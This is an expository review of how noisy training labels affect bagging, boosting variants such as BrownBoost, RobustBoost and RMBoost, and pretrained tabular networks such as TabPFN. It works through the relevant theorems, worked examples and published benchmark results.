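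On an artificial two-class problem, flipping a quarter of the labels raised a single tree's error from 23.1% to 33.1%, but a vote among 100 such trees had an error of only about 5.4%. Ensembles trained on flipped labels had a lower error than bagging on 14 of 15 datasets. On a dataset with 11 vowel sounds, the error fell from 8.0% to 4.0% with half of the labels flipped.

These figures are somewhat too good, because Breiman tried nine flip rates from 10% to 50% and reported the one with the lowest test error for each dataset. The best rate varied from 15% to 50% across datasets, so a user would have to search for it. His other method, output smearing, needs no search. It turns each class into a column of zeros and ones, adds random numbers to the columns and fits the trees to the result. It beat bagging on 13 of the 15 datasets and tied on one.

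The variance formula shows why wrong labels can be harmless here and harmful in a real table. Labels flipped afresh for each tree are independent between trees, so their effect adds to the term (1 − c)σ²/B, which shrinks as the ensemble grows. A clerk's error is the same in every copy of the table, so it adds to cσ², which more trees cannot reduce. Resampling leaves the wrong label out of some trees' samples, which makes part of the shared error independent.

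Breiman did not add permanent wrong labels to his datasets, so his results do not show that flipping protects against them. Flipping probably protects less than small samples do. With two classes and a flip rate of 25%, a mislabelled record keeps its wrong label in 75% of the trees, which is more than the 63% that contain it in standard bagging. Breiman thought flipping might work by reducing the vote's systematic error, which fell on all three artificial problems where he could measure it. On these clean datasets, he still found that AdaBoost's error was about 5% lower than smearing's.

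Decorate, an ensemble method that Melville and colleagues tested alongside bagging and AdaBoost, trains each new tree on the real records plus an equal number of invented ones, whose labels tend to contradict the ensemble's current predictions. It drops any tree that would raise the ensemble's error on the training data. With clean labels, Decorate's error was 0.83 times that of a single tree, compared with 0.87 for bagging. With 20% label noise, the ratios were 0.88 and 0.84. Decorate lost its lead over bagging but kept most of its advantage over a single tree, and unlike AdaBoost it never did worse than one. Its invented labels are deliberately wrong but change from tree to tree, whereas AdaBoost keeps returning to the same wrong labels.

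### Averaging during training

Bagging averages its trees only after they have finished training. A neural ensemble can average during training, which may cancel more of the noise. Kartashev, Rubachev and Babenko (2025), in *Unveiling the Role of Data Uncertainty in Tabular Deep Learning*, studied TabM, a neural network for tabular data that imitates an ensemble. Its branches make separate predictions but share most of their weights.

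A neural network learns by repeatedly adjusting its weights θ against the gradient of its error, which is the direction in which the error grows fastest. Let φ(x) be the network's prediction and let the recorded target be y = f(x) + e, where f(x) is the true value and e is the noise. The gradient of the squared error for one record then splits into two parts:

$$\frac{\partial(\varphi(x)-y)^2}{\partial\theta} = 2\,(\varphi(x)-f(x))\,\frac{\partial\varphi(x)}{\partial\theta} \;-\; 2\,e\,\frac{\partial\varphi(x)}{\partial\theta}$$

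The first part moves the prediction towards the truth, and the second moves it towards the noise. All of TabM's branches train on the same recorded target, so they share the error e, just as bagged trees share the clerk's errors. But the branches depend on the shared weights differently, so their gradients differ in direction, and TabM updates the shared weights with the average of these gradients.

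On artificial data, where f and e are known, Kartashev and colleagues could compute the clean and noisy parts of the gradient separately. Averaging over the branches shortened the noisy part more than the clean part, and the ratio of clean to noisy was higher in TabM than in an ordinary network. If the noisy gradients of 16 branches were equally long and all at right angles to one another, their average would be a quarter as long as each of them, while averaging would not shorten clean gradients that all pointed the same way. The real gradients lie somewhere between these extremes.

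An ordinary ensemble of separately trained networks lacks this protection, because each network fits the noise before their predictions are averaged. On a problem with a saw-shaped boundary and noise that increased from one end to the other, an average of five networks was hardly better than one. TabM followed the true shape much further into the noisy region before it also failed.

Most of their experiments involve predicting numbers, with random noise added to the target, and none of them flips labels. The closest test to label noise involves sorting small photographs into ten classes. On the full images, TabM was 61.0% accurate and an ordinary ensemble 60.9%. With only 50 of the 3,072 pixel values, chosen at random, TabM scored 50.5% and the ordinary ensemble 49.4%. Discarding pixels makes the class of many images uncertain but leaves every label correct, so TabM's one-point advantage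 is only indirect evidence about wrong labels.

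## Can boosting be made robust to wrong labels?

AdaBoost puts heavy weight on mislabelled records because the penalty it minimises grows exponentially as a record falls further on the wrong side of the boundary. To fix this, researchers have proposed several penalties that grow more slowly, but a 2008 theorem shows that slower growth alone guarantees little robustness to wrong labels.

### What a confident mistake costs

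Every boosting method adds up the outputs of its base learners into a score f, and a record's margin m is again its recorded label (+1 or −1) times f. A margin of −5 means that the ensemble confidently predicts the opposite of the recorded label. Mislabelled records end up with large negative margins like this once the ensemble has learned the true rule.

AdaBoost's penalty is e⁻ᵐ. LogitBoost, a variant from around 2000, uses the log loss, ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ), which is nearly equal to −m for large negative margins. BrownBoost and RobustBoost, both by Yoav Freund, one of AdaBoost's inventors, use penalties that level off at 1. They need a target error, the share of training records on which they may give up. Cheamanunkul, Ettinger and Freund (2014), in *Non-Convex Boosting Overcomes Random Label Noise*, give BrownBoost's penalty as

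$$\Phi(m,t)=\frac12\left(1-\operatorname{erf}\frac{m+2\sqrt{\beta}\,(1-t)}{\sqrt{2(1-t)}}\right)$$

Here erf is the error function, an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1, and t is a time variable that runs from 0 to 1. At the start every record has margin 0 and a penalty equal to the target error, which fixes β. Each round increases t while keeping the total penalty constant. When t reaches 1, the penalty curve has become a step, with a penalty of 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, so the average penalty is the training error. *A more robust boosting algorithm* (Freund, 2009) presents RobustBoost, which works similarly but can also require a minimum margin.

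The table gives the penalties at three margins. For BrownBoost and RobustBoost, the target error is 14%.

| Margin | AdaBoost | LogitBoost | BrownBoost, start | RobustBoost, start | Both, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 0.47 | 0.30 | 1 |
| −3 | 20.1 | 3.0 | 0.97 | 0.72 | 1 |
| −5 | 148.4 | 5.0 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1 |

A record's weight in the next round is the slope of its penalty. In AdaBoost, a record at a margin of −5 weighs 55 times as much as one at −1. In LogitBoost, the weights at −1, −3 and −5 are 0.73, 0.95 and 0.99, and no record can weigh more than 1. At the start of a BrownBoost run, the weight peaks near −1, is 16% of that peak at −3 and is practically zero at −5, so records that far out stop influencing the ensemble, whether they are mislabelled or just hard to classify.

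### Long and Servedio's theorem

LogitBoost's bounded weights do not protect it in the worst case. In *The perils of being unhinged*, Long and Servedio (2021) restate a theorem they published in 2008 and, at greater length, in 2010. It concerns convex potentials, which are losses φ(m) that are convex, have a continuous derivative, never increase, slope downwards at m = 0 and tend to zero as m grows. The losses used by AdaBoost and LogitBoost are both convex potentials.

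For any convex potential φ and any flip rate ρ strictly between 0 and ½, there is a distribution on three points in the plane that some linear classifier classifies perfectly with a margin γ > 0. On that distribution, every linear classifier that minimises the average of φ on the noisy labels misclassifies exactly half of the probability mass.

The theorem shows that for each loss and each flip rate, there is a problem on which noise ruins boosting. It does not show that this happens on every problem, or on typical ones.

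This example uses LogitBoost's loss and ρ = 0.1. All the points belong to the positive class. The strong point (1, 0) and the puller (0.05, 0.25) each have probability ¼, and the penaliser (0.05, −0.05) has probability ½. The score is f = ax₁ + bx₂, so a = 3 and b = 0 classifies every point correctly.

When 10% of labels are wrong, this loss is lowest when every point scores ln 9, or about 2.2. Weights of a = 44 and b = 0 would give the puller and the penaliser that score, but the strong point would score 44, and each of its flipped copies would have a loss of 44. This keeps a near 3, which gives the puller and the penaliser a score of only 0.15 when b = 0. Raising b increases the puller's score five times as fast as it lowers the penaliser's, and the penaliser counts only twice as much as the puller in the loss, so b rises too.

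The minimum is at a = 2.92 and b = 3.54. The strong point scores 2.92, the puller 1.03 and the penaliser −0.03. Because the penaliser's score is negative, the classifier gets half of the distribution wrong. Its average penalty is 0.54, compared with 0.56 for the perfect classifier with a = 3 and b = 0. With clean labels there are no flipped copies, so a can grow without limit and the problem disappears.

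Freund points out that this failure is underfitting, unlike the overfitting of a tree that copies a clerk's error. The classifier is already wrong on its own training data, and more data will not help.

### Is the loss or the model to blame?

Many later papers concluded from the theorem that convex losses were at fault. Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2022) disagree in *What killed the Convex Booster?*. The log loss is proper, so predicting the true probability minimises its expected value. In the example, the probability that the recorded label is positive is 90% at every point, and a model that learned this would classify every point correctly. The linear model cannot learn it because its score cannot take the same value at all three points.

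Mansour and colleagues prove two results that support this diagnosis. Proper losses that treat the two classes unequally also fail on linear models, and their accuracy can even fall below 50%. But their algorithm, ModaBoost, finds the best possible classifier on Long and Servedio's points at any noise level if it builds decision trees, nearest-neighbour classifiers or certain other flexible models. It does so with the same boosting scheme as the algorithm in the theorem, and a tree needs only three leaves, each with a probability of 90%. Mansour and colleagues attribute the problem to the restricted form that researchers give to each part, whether loss, algorithm or model, rather than to linear models alone.

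The proof assumes that the learner trains on the whole domain, so it does not address unseen cases. This matters in Freund's larger version of the problem, which has 21 yes/no attributes and, for each class, 97,020 possible patterns of the penalisers alone. A table of 800 records will hardly ever contain the same pattern twice, so a tree cannot give each pattern a leaf with enough records for a vote. Flexible models avoid the underfitting in Long and Servedio's example, but on finite tables they risk copying individual wrong labels.

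Changing the loss while keeping the linear model can produce a classifier that symmetric noise does not change but that is inaccurate even with clean labels. The theorem does not cover the unhinged loss, 1 − m, because this loss falls below zero instead of levelling off, and van Rooyen and colleagues proved that symmetric noise does not change the classifier it selects. Long and Servedio's 2021 paper shows that this classifier can be inaccurate without any noise. Their example again has three positive points: (1, 0) and (γ, √(1 − γ²)), each with probability ¼, and (γ, −2γ) with probability ½, where γ is below 0.09. The unhinged loss points the weights towards the average of the points. With γ = 0.05, the weights are proportional to (0.29, 0.20) and the third point scores −0.006, so the classifier gets half of the cases wrong with perfectly clean labels.

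| Result | Loss | Models | What it proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and Servedio, 2008 and 2010 | any convex potential | linear | For every flip rate, some separable problem leads to 50% error |
| van Rooyen and colleagues | unhinged | linear, limited weights | Symmetric noise leaves the classifier unchanged |
| Long and Servedio, 2021 | unhinged | linear, limited weights | Some separable problems lead to 50% error without noise |
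| Mansour and colleagues | proper, including unequal treatment of the classes | linear | For every flip rate, some problem leads to at least 50% error |
| Mansour and colleagues | the same | trees, nearest neighbours and others | Boosting finds the best classifier on the 2008 problem |

The unhinged loss does reasonably well on natural data. Long and Servedio explain that, for linear models, minimising it is closely related to Gaussian naive Bayes with the same variance for every attribute. It is therefore stable like naive Bayes, but it also ignores how attributes combine. It works poorly for boosting, as it did with XGBoost, because the base learner can return the same rule in every round.

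### Boosters that give up on records

Boosting methods that give up on records they keep misclassifying work well on the problem designed to defeat convex losses. In Freund's version, the true label agrees with all 21 attributes for a quarter of the records, with the first eleven for another quarter, and with a scattered eleven for the remaining half, so a majority vote of the attributes always gives the true label. The noise then flips some of the recorded labels. Each base learner is a single attribute. Cheamanunkul and colleagues trained on 1,600 records, tested on new ones and let BrownBoost and RobustBoost adjust their own target error. The table gives the share of predictions that differ from the true labels.

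| Wrong labels | AdaBoost | LogitBoost | BrownBoost | RobustBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23% | 22% | 0% | 1% |
| 20% | 23% | 23% | 3% | 5% |
| 30% | 24% | 24% | 9% | 12% |
| 30%, wider margin | 12% | 11% | 4% | 3% |

AdaBoost and LogitBoost stay near 24% error because they classify the scattered half of the records almost at random. In the last row, the true label of those records agrees with 13 attributes instead of 11, which halves the error of both methods. The theorem's problems are hard partly because their margins are thin.

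Freund had found similar errors at 10% noise, with 24.3% for AdaBoost, 22.6% for LogitBoost and 5.5% for RobustBoost. RobustBoost's error fell to 0.9% when it also aimed for a minimum margin.

BrownBoost and RobustBoost need the right target error. With 30% of labels wrong, both had an error of 28% on the true training labels when the target was 28%, and zero when it was 32%. With 10% wrong, a target of 8% led to an error of 40%. The automatic adjustment starts with a target of zero and raises it slightly whenever the clock stops advancing.

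Gains on real data were much smaller. On satellite image measurements with 20% noise and 1,126 training records, Cheamanunkul and colleagues report an AUC of 0.946 for AdaBoost, 0.942 for LogitBoost, 0.961 for BrownBoost and 0.966 for RobustBoost. With clean labels and four times as many records, the two convex methods, AdaBoost and LogitBoost, both scored 0.983 and the other two about 0.976, so giving up on records slightly lowers AUC when the labels are right.

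An earlier study, *An Empirical Comparison of Three Boosting Algorithms on Real Data Sets* (2003), is less favourable to BrownBoost. McDonald, Hand and Eckley, who had not invented any of the methods, boosted stumps (trees with a single split) on four datasets of 178 to 699 rows. They gave 20% of the records a wrong class and calculated BrownBoost's setting from the true noise rate. The table shows test errors.

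| Dataset | AdaBoost, clean | AdaBoost, 20% noise | LogitBoost, 20% noise | BrownBoost, 20% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 4.8% | 23.8% | 23.8% | 23.0% |
| Credit | 10.5% | 31.6% | 28.1% | 28.9% |
| Wine | 4.1% | 28.7% | 25.6% | 25.5% |
| Balance | 18.5% | 33.7% | 24.7% | 28.0% |

BrownBoost beat AdaBoost everywhere but was no better than LogitBoost overall, which surprised McDonald and colleagues. LogitBoost ran for at most 20 rounds and AdaBoost for up to 100, so early stopping may explain part of LogitBoost's success. The test labels were probably noisy too. If 20% of them were wrong, observed errors of 23.8% and 23.0% on the breast cancer data would correspond to true errors of about 6% and 5%, so the three methods would be nearly equal there.

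Flip rates that differ between the classes need a different correction. Bootkrajang and Kabán (2013), in *Boosting in the presence of label noise*, replace AdaBoost's penalty with a mixture of the penalties for both possible labels, weighted by the flip rates. If a bank records 30% of its defaults as repaid, the penalty for a loan recorded as repaid becomes 0.7e⁻ᶠ + 0.3eᶠ, where f is the score. It is lowest at f = 0.42 and rises on both sides, so it also penalises too much confidence in the recorded label. In effect, the mixture moves the cut-off on the noisy probability from 0.5 to 0.71, a little beyond the correct 0.65. Bootkrajang and Kabán describe the objective as non-convex, but for fixed flip rates it is a sum of convex functions, and it still grows exponentially.

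rBoost can estimate the flip rates from the noisy data or take them as given. The base learner was either ordinary logistic regression or a version that allows for flipped labels. The table shows mean test errors over seven datasets with clean test labels.

| Base learner and noise | AdaBoost | rBoost, estimated rates | rBoost, true rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary, 30% symmetric | 19.1% | 18.9% | 19.1% |
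| ordinary, 30% asymmetric | 27.3% | 27.2% | 22.0% |
| noise-aware, 30% symmetric | 16.7% | 16.9% | 17.3% |
| noise-aware, 30% asymmetric | 23.1% | 23.0% | 17.5% |

The new loss did not help under symmetric noise. Under asymmetric noise, it helped a great deal when given the true flip rates but hardly at all when given estimated ones. However, calibrating the estimates on just 20 records with trusted labels cut the error on one dataset from 23.8% to 15.7%. The noise-aware base learner also seemed to help AdaBoost, but mainly because it needed fewer rounds. After enough rounds, AdaBoost did about equally badly with and without it.

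### Learning rate, leaf penalties, subsampling and early stopping

XGBoost, CatBoost and LightGBM normally minimise log loss when there are two classes. Log loss is a convex potential, so Long and Servedio's theorem applies directly when the trees are stumps on yes/no attributes, because these add up to a linear model. With deeper trees, the main risk is that the ensemble fits individual wrong labels, and the usual settings affect how quickly that happens.

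Suppose loan D is wrongly labelled "defaulted" and lies among good borrowers whom the model gives a 10% chance of default. If a tree puts the loan in a leaf of its own, its residual is 0.9 and its curvature is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. With a leaf penalty λ, the leaf's output is 0.9/(0.09 + λ), which is 10 when λ = 0 and 0.83 when λ = 1. A leaf with 100 such records, all labelled "defaulted", would output 10 without the penalty and 9 with λ = 1. The penalty therefore reduces the output by 92% for the leaf with one record but by only 10% for the leaf with 100.

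A learning rate of 0.3 reduces the step for loan D further, to 0.25. D's score starts at −2.2, and 12 rounds would push it above zero, where the model classifies D as a default. At a learning rate of 0.1 it would take 37 rounds. A run of several hundred rounds would still push the score above zero, so these two settings only delay the point at which the model copies D's label.

A minimum leaf size can prevent it. By default, XGBoost requires the curvatures in a leaf to add up to at least 1. Where the model gives a 10% chance of default, a leaf needs at least 12 records, and where it gives 2%, at least 52. Loan D would share its leaf with at least 11 good borrowers, whose residuals of −0.1 each add up to −1.1 and outweigh its 0.9. Near the decision boundary, where the model is undecided, four records are enough, so a wrong label may share its leaf with only three others.

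Row subsampling trains each tree on a random subset of the rows. In bagging, small samples protect against a wrong label because most trees are trained without it. The protection is weaker in boosting because each tree corrects the errors that remain, so if one tree is trained without loan D, D's residual remains for the next tree that includes it. Sampling half of the rows roughly doubles the number of rounds needed to copy D's label.

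Early stopping makes use of these delays by checking the error on held-out records after each round and ending training when it no longer falls. Symmetric noise preserves the ranking of classifiers by error rate, so Bootkrajang and Kabán's argument that validation on noisy labels is unreliable holds mainly for noise that favours one class. Early stopping cannot fix a model that is too rigid. Mansour and colleagues prove that, for any limit on the number of rounds, there is a version of Long and Servedio's problem on which a linear booster reaches 50% error within that limit.

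There is little direct evidence on noisy labels. Jackson and colleagues' tuned CatBoost withstood label noise well and Le Baher and colleagues' untuned XGBoost did not, but the two studies also used different tables. Neither study varied the learning rate, leaf penalty, subsampling and number of rounds one at a time. The arithmetic above suggests that leaf size and the number of rounds matter most.

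### Guarding against the worst case

Robust Minimax Boosting, or RMBoost, avoids choosing a penalty. Mazuelas and Álvarez (2025), in *Robust Minimax Boosting with Performance Guarantees*, consider every distribution that resembles the training table, in the sense that each base learner's average agreement with the labels differs from its value in the table by at most λ. They look for the classifier whose worst error over all these distributions is lowest, which turns out to be a linear optimisation problem. With f(x) as the weighted sum of the base learners and μ as the weights, it is

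$$\min_{\mu}\ \frac12-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n y_i f(x_i)+\lambda\sum_j|\mu_j| \quad\text{subject to}\quad -\frac12\le f(x)\le\frac12$$

RMBoost minimises an unhinged loss with a cap on the scores and a penalty on the weights. Each record contributes ½ − yf(x) to the loss, and the cap keeps this value between 0 and 1. The strength of the penalty, λ, is 1/√n by default. Each round adds the tree that would most improve the solution, re-solves the problem for all the trees so far and drops trees that no longer help.

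The guarantee covers any pattern of wrong labels, even one an adversary picks. Let P be the share of wrong labels, e a bound on the sampling error, and d the sum of the absolute differences between the learned weights and the weights from unlimited clean data. If the optimisation is exact, noise and limited data together raise the error by at most (e + 2P + λ)d. When P is below ½, a second bound replaces 2P with twice the standard deviation of the flip rates and divides the whole bound by 1 − 2P. Under symmetric noise that standard deviation is zero, so with enough data the noise does no harm.

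These bounds can be loose. With P = 10% and d = 1, the first allows 20 extra percentage points of error. They also apply to a classifier that picks classes at random in proportion to its scores. The ordinary version, which picks the more likely class, may have up to twice the random classifier's error.

Capping the scores does not fix a restricted model either. On Long and Servedio's clean problem for the unhinged loss, with the two coordinates as the only base learners and γ = 0.05, RMBoost's solution has weights 0.5 and 0.48. The third point scores −0.02, and half of the cases are again misclassified. The guarantee relative to the best possible error therefore requires base learners that can together approximate the best classifier, as large enough trees can.

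Mazuelas and Álvarez tested nine boosting methods on eight datasets of 540 to 1,055 rows. They used both symmetric noise and adversarial noise, which flips the labels of the examples that a booster trained on clean data had classified most confidently. The table gives average errors over the datasets for six of the methods, calculated from the rounded results for each dataset.

| Method | Clean | 10% symmetric | 20% symmetric | 20% adversarial |
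|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaBoost | 18.3% | 22.3% | 26.9% | 34.8% |
| LogitBoost | 18.7% | 21.9% | 26.3% | 35.0% |
| BrownBoost | 19.9% | 22.4% | 26.4% | 33.8% |
| RobustBoost | 19.5% | 22.5% | 26.8% | 34.8% |
| XGBoost, squared loss | 21.4% | 23.3% | 24.3% | 29.9% |
| RMBoost | 17.9% | 19.7% | 23.4% | 26.6% |

RMBoost has the lowest average in every column. XGBoost with the squared loss, which tolerates symmetric noise in linear models, lost less accuracy than RMBoost at 20% symmetric noise but was less accurate without added noise. Default settings may have hurt BrownBoost and RobustBoost, which depend heavily on their target error. The figures at 20% symmetric noise are also somewhat uncertain, because the paper's summary gives RMBoost's increase in error as 4.1 points, but its results for the separate datasets imply about 5.5.

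RMBoost's advantage shrinks on larger datasets. With 5,000 training rows from each of three big datasets and 20% symmetric noise, its error rates were 24%, 36% and 23%, against 26%, 37% and 24% for AdaBoost. The comparison includes XGBoost only with squared loss, not its usual log loss, and leaves out LightGBM and CatBoost. RMBoost is slower than AdaBoost because it solves an optimisation problem in every round.

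### Judging records by their history

Capping the penalty treats every large error the same way, whether the record is mislabelled or merely difficult. In *ITBoost*, Su, Zhao and colleagues (2026) try to tell the two apart by how a record's residual changes from round to round. They expect it to change regularly if the record is difficult but correctly labelled, and erratically if it is mislabelled.

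After every round, ITBoost stores the sign of each record's residual as a string of ones and zeros. It measures how hard each string is to compress with the Lempel–Ziv method, which counts new patterns, and rescales the results across all records to a number C between 0 and 1. It then fits the next tree with weights |g|·e⁻ᶜ, where g is the residual, so the most erratic record keeps 37% of its weight. This discount is mild. A record with a residual of 0.9 starts with nine times the weight of one with a residual of 0.1, and would still have more than three times as much if it received the full discount and the other received none.

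A more basic difficulty is that residuals never change sign under the log loss, which Su and colleagues use in their theoretical analysis. A residual is the label (1 or 0) minus a probability, so it is always positive for records labelled 1 and negative for records labelled 0. Every history would then be a constant string, and all would be equally easy to compress. The method can distinguish records only under a loss whose residuals can change sign, such as the squared error, where a score can overshoot its label.

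The guarantee is also weak. It assumes that mislabelled records have more complex histories than correct ones, and concludes that ITBoost reduces the error faster when this gap is wider. The conclusion does not follow, because one step of the proof requires a minimum difference between two records' trust weights, while the condition it uses only sets a maximum.

The experiments compare ITBoost with XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost, all at default settings, on five two-class datasets. The table shows accuracy without added noise.

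| Dataset | XGBoost | LightGBM | CatBoost | ITBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OVA_Uterus | 90.3% | 91.9% | 91.9% | 94.4% |
| Madelon | 81.5% | 82.0% | 84.4% | 92.0% |
| Jasmine | 79.6% | 80.5% | 80.9% | 91.8% |
| Bioresponse | 79.8% | 79.8% | 79.2% | 91.7% |
| Credit card fraud | 96.4% | 96.9% | 97.1% | 97.3% |

Without any added noise, ITBoost led all three rivals by 11 or 12 points on Jasmine and Bioresponse, far more than would be expected from discounting some records by at most 63%. The result needs independent replication before the gain is attributed to the handling of wrong labels. Su and colleagues added noise only to Jasmine, which has 2,984 rows, testing symmetric label noise, asymmetric label noise and attribute noise. They report that ITBoost stayed well ahead while the others declined steadily, but they show this only as curves, without giving the numbers. ITBoost took 14 seconds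 to train on Jasmine, against 0.2 for LightGBM.

The ITBoost paper also excludes systematic errors from the method's scope. If a company always records a certain type of fraud as normal traffic, the residuals of those records are large but steady. Correct records that are hard to learn have the same pattern, so ITBoost would treat the mislabelled records as correct.

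## Do neural networks trained in advance to imitate Bayesian averaging tolerate wrong labels?

A boosting program is trained from scratch on each new table, so its penalties and settings are its only protection against wrong labels. TabPFN and TabICL, neural networks for tabular data, were trained beforehand on millions of other tables, all or nearly all of them artificial. Given a labelled table and some new rows, they predict the missing labels in a single pass, without changing their weights.

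The method imitates Bayesian averaging, as Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *TabPFN*, explain for statisticians. Let D be the training table and π a possible source of such tables, meaning a joint distribution of attributes and labels. A Bayesian weights every source by its probability given D and averages their predictions:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int \pi(y \mid x)\, p(\pi \mid D)\, d\pi$$

One can compute this average exactly for a small family, such as the attribute subsets of a naive Bayes classifier, but not for every rule that a real table might follow. The developers therefore train a network to approximate it. They draw a source at random, generate a table from it, hide the labels of some rows and let the network predict them from the rest. They adjust the weights to reduce −log q, where q is the probability the network gave to the hidden label. Averaged over all generated tables,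 this loss is lowest when q equals the Bayesian average, because that is the true probability of the hidden label given everything the network receives.

The program that generates the training tables serves as the prior. For TabPFN, it draws a random graph in which each variable is a function of some others plus a random term. The functions are small neural networks or decision trees. Some variables become the columns of the table and one becomes the label. The 2025 version, TabPFNv2, has about 7 million weights and was trained on about 130 million tables. Qu and colleagues trained TabICLv2, with 28 million weights, on about 35 million tables.

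Both networks are transformers, whose layers update each part of the table with information from other parts, weighted by learned attention. TabPFNv2 represents every cell separately and alternates between combining information along rows and along columns. TabICLv2 first compresses each row into a single list of numbers and then combines information across rows, which takes less computation on wide tables.

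An average of this kind should behave like strong regularisation, because it gives little weight to a complicated rule that fits well only by matching one odd label. The network's weights are also fixed, so it can't slowly memorise labels as boosting does over hundreds of rounds. It could still copy the label of a similar row, as a single nearest neighbour does, so its protection depends on what it learned beforehand. Its caution shows in curve fitting. When Zhang, Tan and colleagues supplied 11 noisy points on a zigzag line, TabPFN predicted a constant, while Gaussian process regression, a standard Bayesian method, roughly followed the line.

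### Noise in the artificial tables

The weight the network gives a label depends on how reliable labels were in its training tables. Suppose a simple rule, such as predicting default after a missed payment, fits a bank's records except for a few borrowers in one small group. A more complicated rule makes an exception for that group and fits every label. Many other exceptions are possible, so we give the simple rule 100 times the prior probability of this complicated one. The table gives the posterior probability of the simple rule, assuming these are the only two candidates.

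| Labels that contradict the simple rule | No wrong labels in the prior | 5% wrong | 20% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 84% | 96% |
| 2 | 0% | 22% | 86% |
| 3 | 0% | 1.4% | 61% |
| 4 | 0% | 0.1% | 28% |

If the prior contains only correct labels, a single wrong label rules out a simple rule that fits all the others. If the prior includes labels flipped at a rate ρ, each label that contradicts the simple rule divides its odds, relative to a rule that fits that label, by (1 − ρ)/ρ, which is 19 at a flip rate of 5% and 4 at 20%. Too little noise in the artificial training tables would make a network copy errors, and too much would make it overlook real exceptions. A prior with a mixture of noise levels removes the need to choose one level, because the network can infer it from the rest of the table.

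The generator does not need a separate step that flips labels, because a two-class table with 20% symmetric noise looks exactly like one whose classes overlap so much that neither ever has a probability above 80%. Both generators produce overlapping classes, because the label partly depends on quantities that the table leaves out, but it is less clear how often they produce tables with heavy overlap everywhere. Qu and colleagues discard artificial tables on which a simple tree ensemble can't beat a constant prediction, which removes about 35% of the classification tables in the first stage of training. This filter made training converge better but probably removes many of the noisiest tables. They published their generator, so others can check, but the 130 million tables behind TabPFNv2 are proprietary.

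*Symmetry Reveals Layerwise Dynamics* (2026) reports a small experiment in which transformers trained on artificial classification tasks with 30% of the labels flipped to a random wrong class. They reached about the same accuracy as standard methods, and their weights settled into the same pattern as without noise. The procedure they learned resembles mean shift, which repeatedly moves each point towards the average of the points around it. So a transformer can learn to average over wrong labels, at least when new tasks resemble its training tasks.

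If a network trained in advance does not tolerate wrong labels, more data may not help. Zhang, Tan and colleagues gave TabPFN a regression problem with 100 attributes, all equally important. It did much worse than ordinary least squares and did not improve with more rows. They suspect that such problems were rare in the artificial tables used to train TabPFN. The same could happen with a pattern of label errors that is absent from those tables.

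### Tests with random errors

Zhang, Tan and colleagues also ran the most careful simulation, using two artificial five-attribute problems modelled on those of Cannings and colleagues. In one, 90% of the records belong to the common class, and each class forms a round cloud, with the centres three standard deviations apart. In the other, the more likely class changes at a circle, which no straight boundary can follow. They flipped training labels at rates from 0.1 to 0.4, tested on 10,000 clean records and repeated everything 1,000 times. They compared TabPFNv2 with linear discriminant analysis and with a nearest-neighbour classifier, choosing the number of neighbours by cross-validation.

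With clean labels, TabPFN matched the best possible classifier once it had more than 2,000 training records, and at a flip rate of 0.3 it came close with 5,000 or more. Nearest neighbours were generally less robust. Linear discriminant analysis failed on the circle, which a linear boundary cannot fit, and did not tolerate the noise on the round clouds.

The methods differ little in absolute terms on the round clouds, where the lowest possible error is 3.4%. At a flip rate of 0.3, linear discriminant analysis would have an error of about 4.4% there with unlimited data. Methods can lose more accuracy on the circle, where the lowest possible error is 19.6% and always predicting the more common class gives 39.3%.

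With small training sets, TabPFN did clearly worse at a label-noise rate of 0.4 than at 0.3. This is expected, because going from 0.3 to 0.4 quadruples the number of labels needed to decide a close case. The comparison did not include a tree ensemble or a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel. Cannings and colleagues proved that such a support vector machine can reach the best possible error under this kind of noise.

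Hu and Ghelichi (2026), in *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning*, flipped up to 35% of the labels in an artificial table with 6,000 rows and 16 attributes, only two of which affected the class. TabPFN's AUC did not fall. They presumably kept the test labels clean, because flipping 35% of those would lower an AUC of 0.97 to about 0.64 for any classifier. The result is limited evidence of robustness, because symmetric noise preserves the ranking of cases, and even at 35% the 6,000 labels carry as much information about a case near the class boundary as 540 clean ones, which is plenty for two useful attributes. Hu and Ghelichi tested no other classifier, and a regularised logistic regression might have done as well.

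They also found that, with 35% of the labels flipped, the network's last layer still directed most of its attention to the two useful attributes. In an early layer, the label column attended less to itself than to the attributes. They hypothesise that this may mean the network discounts unreliable labels, but attention weights alone can't confirm it.

The main test on real tables comes from Qu and colleagues, who developed TabICLv2. They used the six two-class datasets in the TabArena benchmark on which the best known AUC was highest, reasoning that these had little noise to begin with. They replaced between 0% and 50% of the training labels with random ones, over five random splits. TabICLv2 and RealTabPFN-2.5, a version of TabPFN trained further on real tables, tended to lose less performance than tree-based methods. The results are reported only as curves.

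With two classes, replacing 50% of the labels at random makes only about 25% of them wrong, so the test stops at a flip rate of 0.25. The test also used only the six easiest datasets, which limits what can be concluded from it, because random errors do the least harm where the classes are well separated. The tree-based models were strong competitors, though. CatBoost had good default settings, early stopping and an average over eight models, and it still declined more than the pretrained network.

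Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) set the hardest standard in *TabPFN beyond Tabular Data*, because TabPFN had to beat the best of eight other classifiers in each run. They turned images, texts and sound recordings into tables by running them through pretrained networks, then compared TabPFN-2.5 with nearest neighbours, logistic regression, a linear support vector machine, a random forest, XGBoost, LightGBM, CatBoost and a small neural network. The noise test used one ten-class dataset of each kind, with five random repetitions and symmetric noise in the training labels only.

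TabPFN did better against its rivals as label noise increased. When the tables kept as many columns as TabPFN could handle, it almost never beat the best rival on clean labels. With 10% of labels wrong, it won more than half of the runs when there were at least 400 examples per class. With 20% wrong, it won between 53% and 80% of the runs when there were at least 50 examples per class.

A win rate doesn't measure how much TabPFN won by or how far its own accuracy fell. The rivals also ran with their libraries' default settings. Nearest neighbours used five votes, though noisy labels require more, and logistic regression on hundreds of columns would probably need a heavier penalty when a fifth of the labels are wrong. TabPFN conveniently has no such settings to choose, but part of its lead might disappear against tuned rivals.

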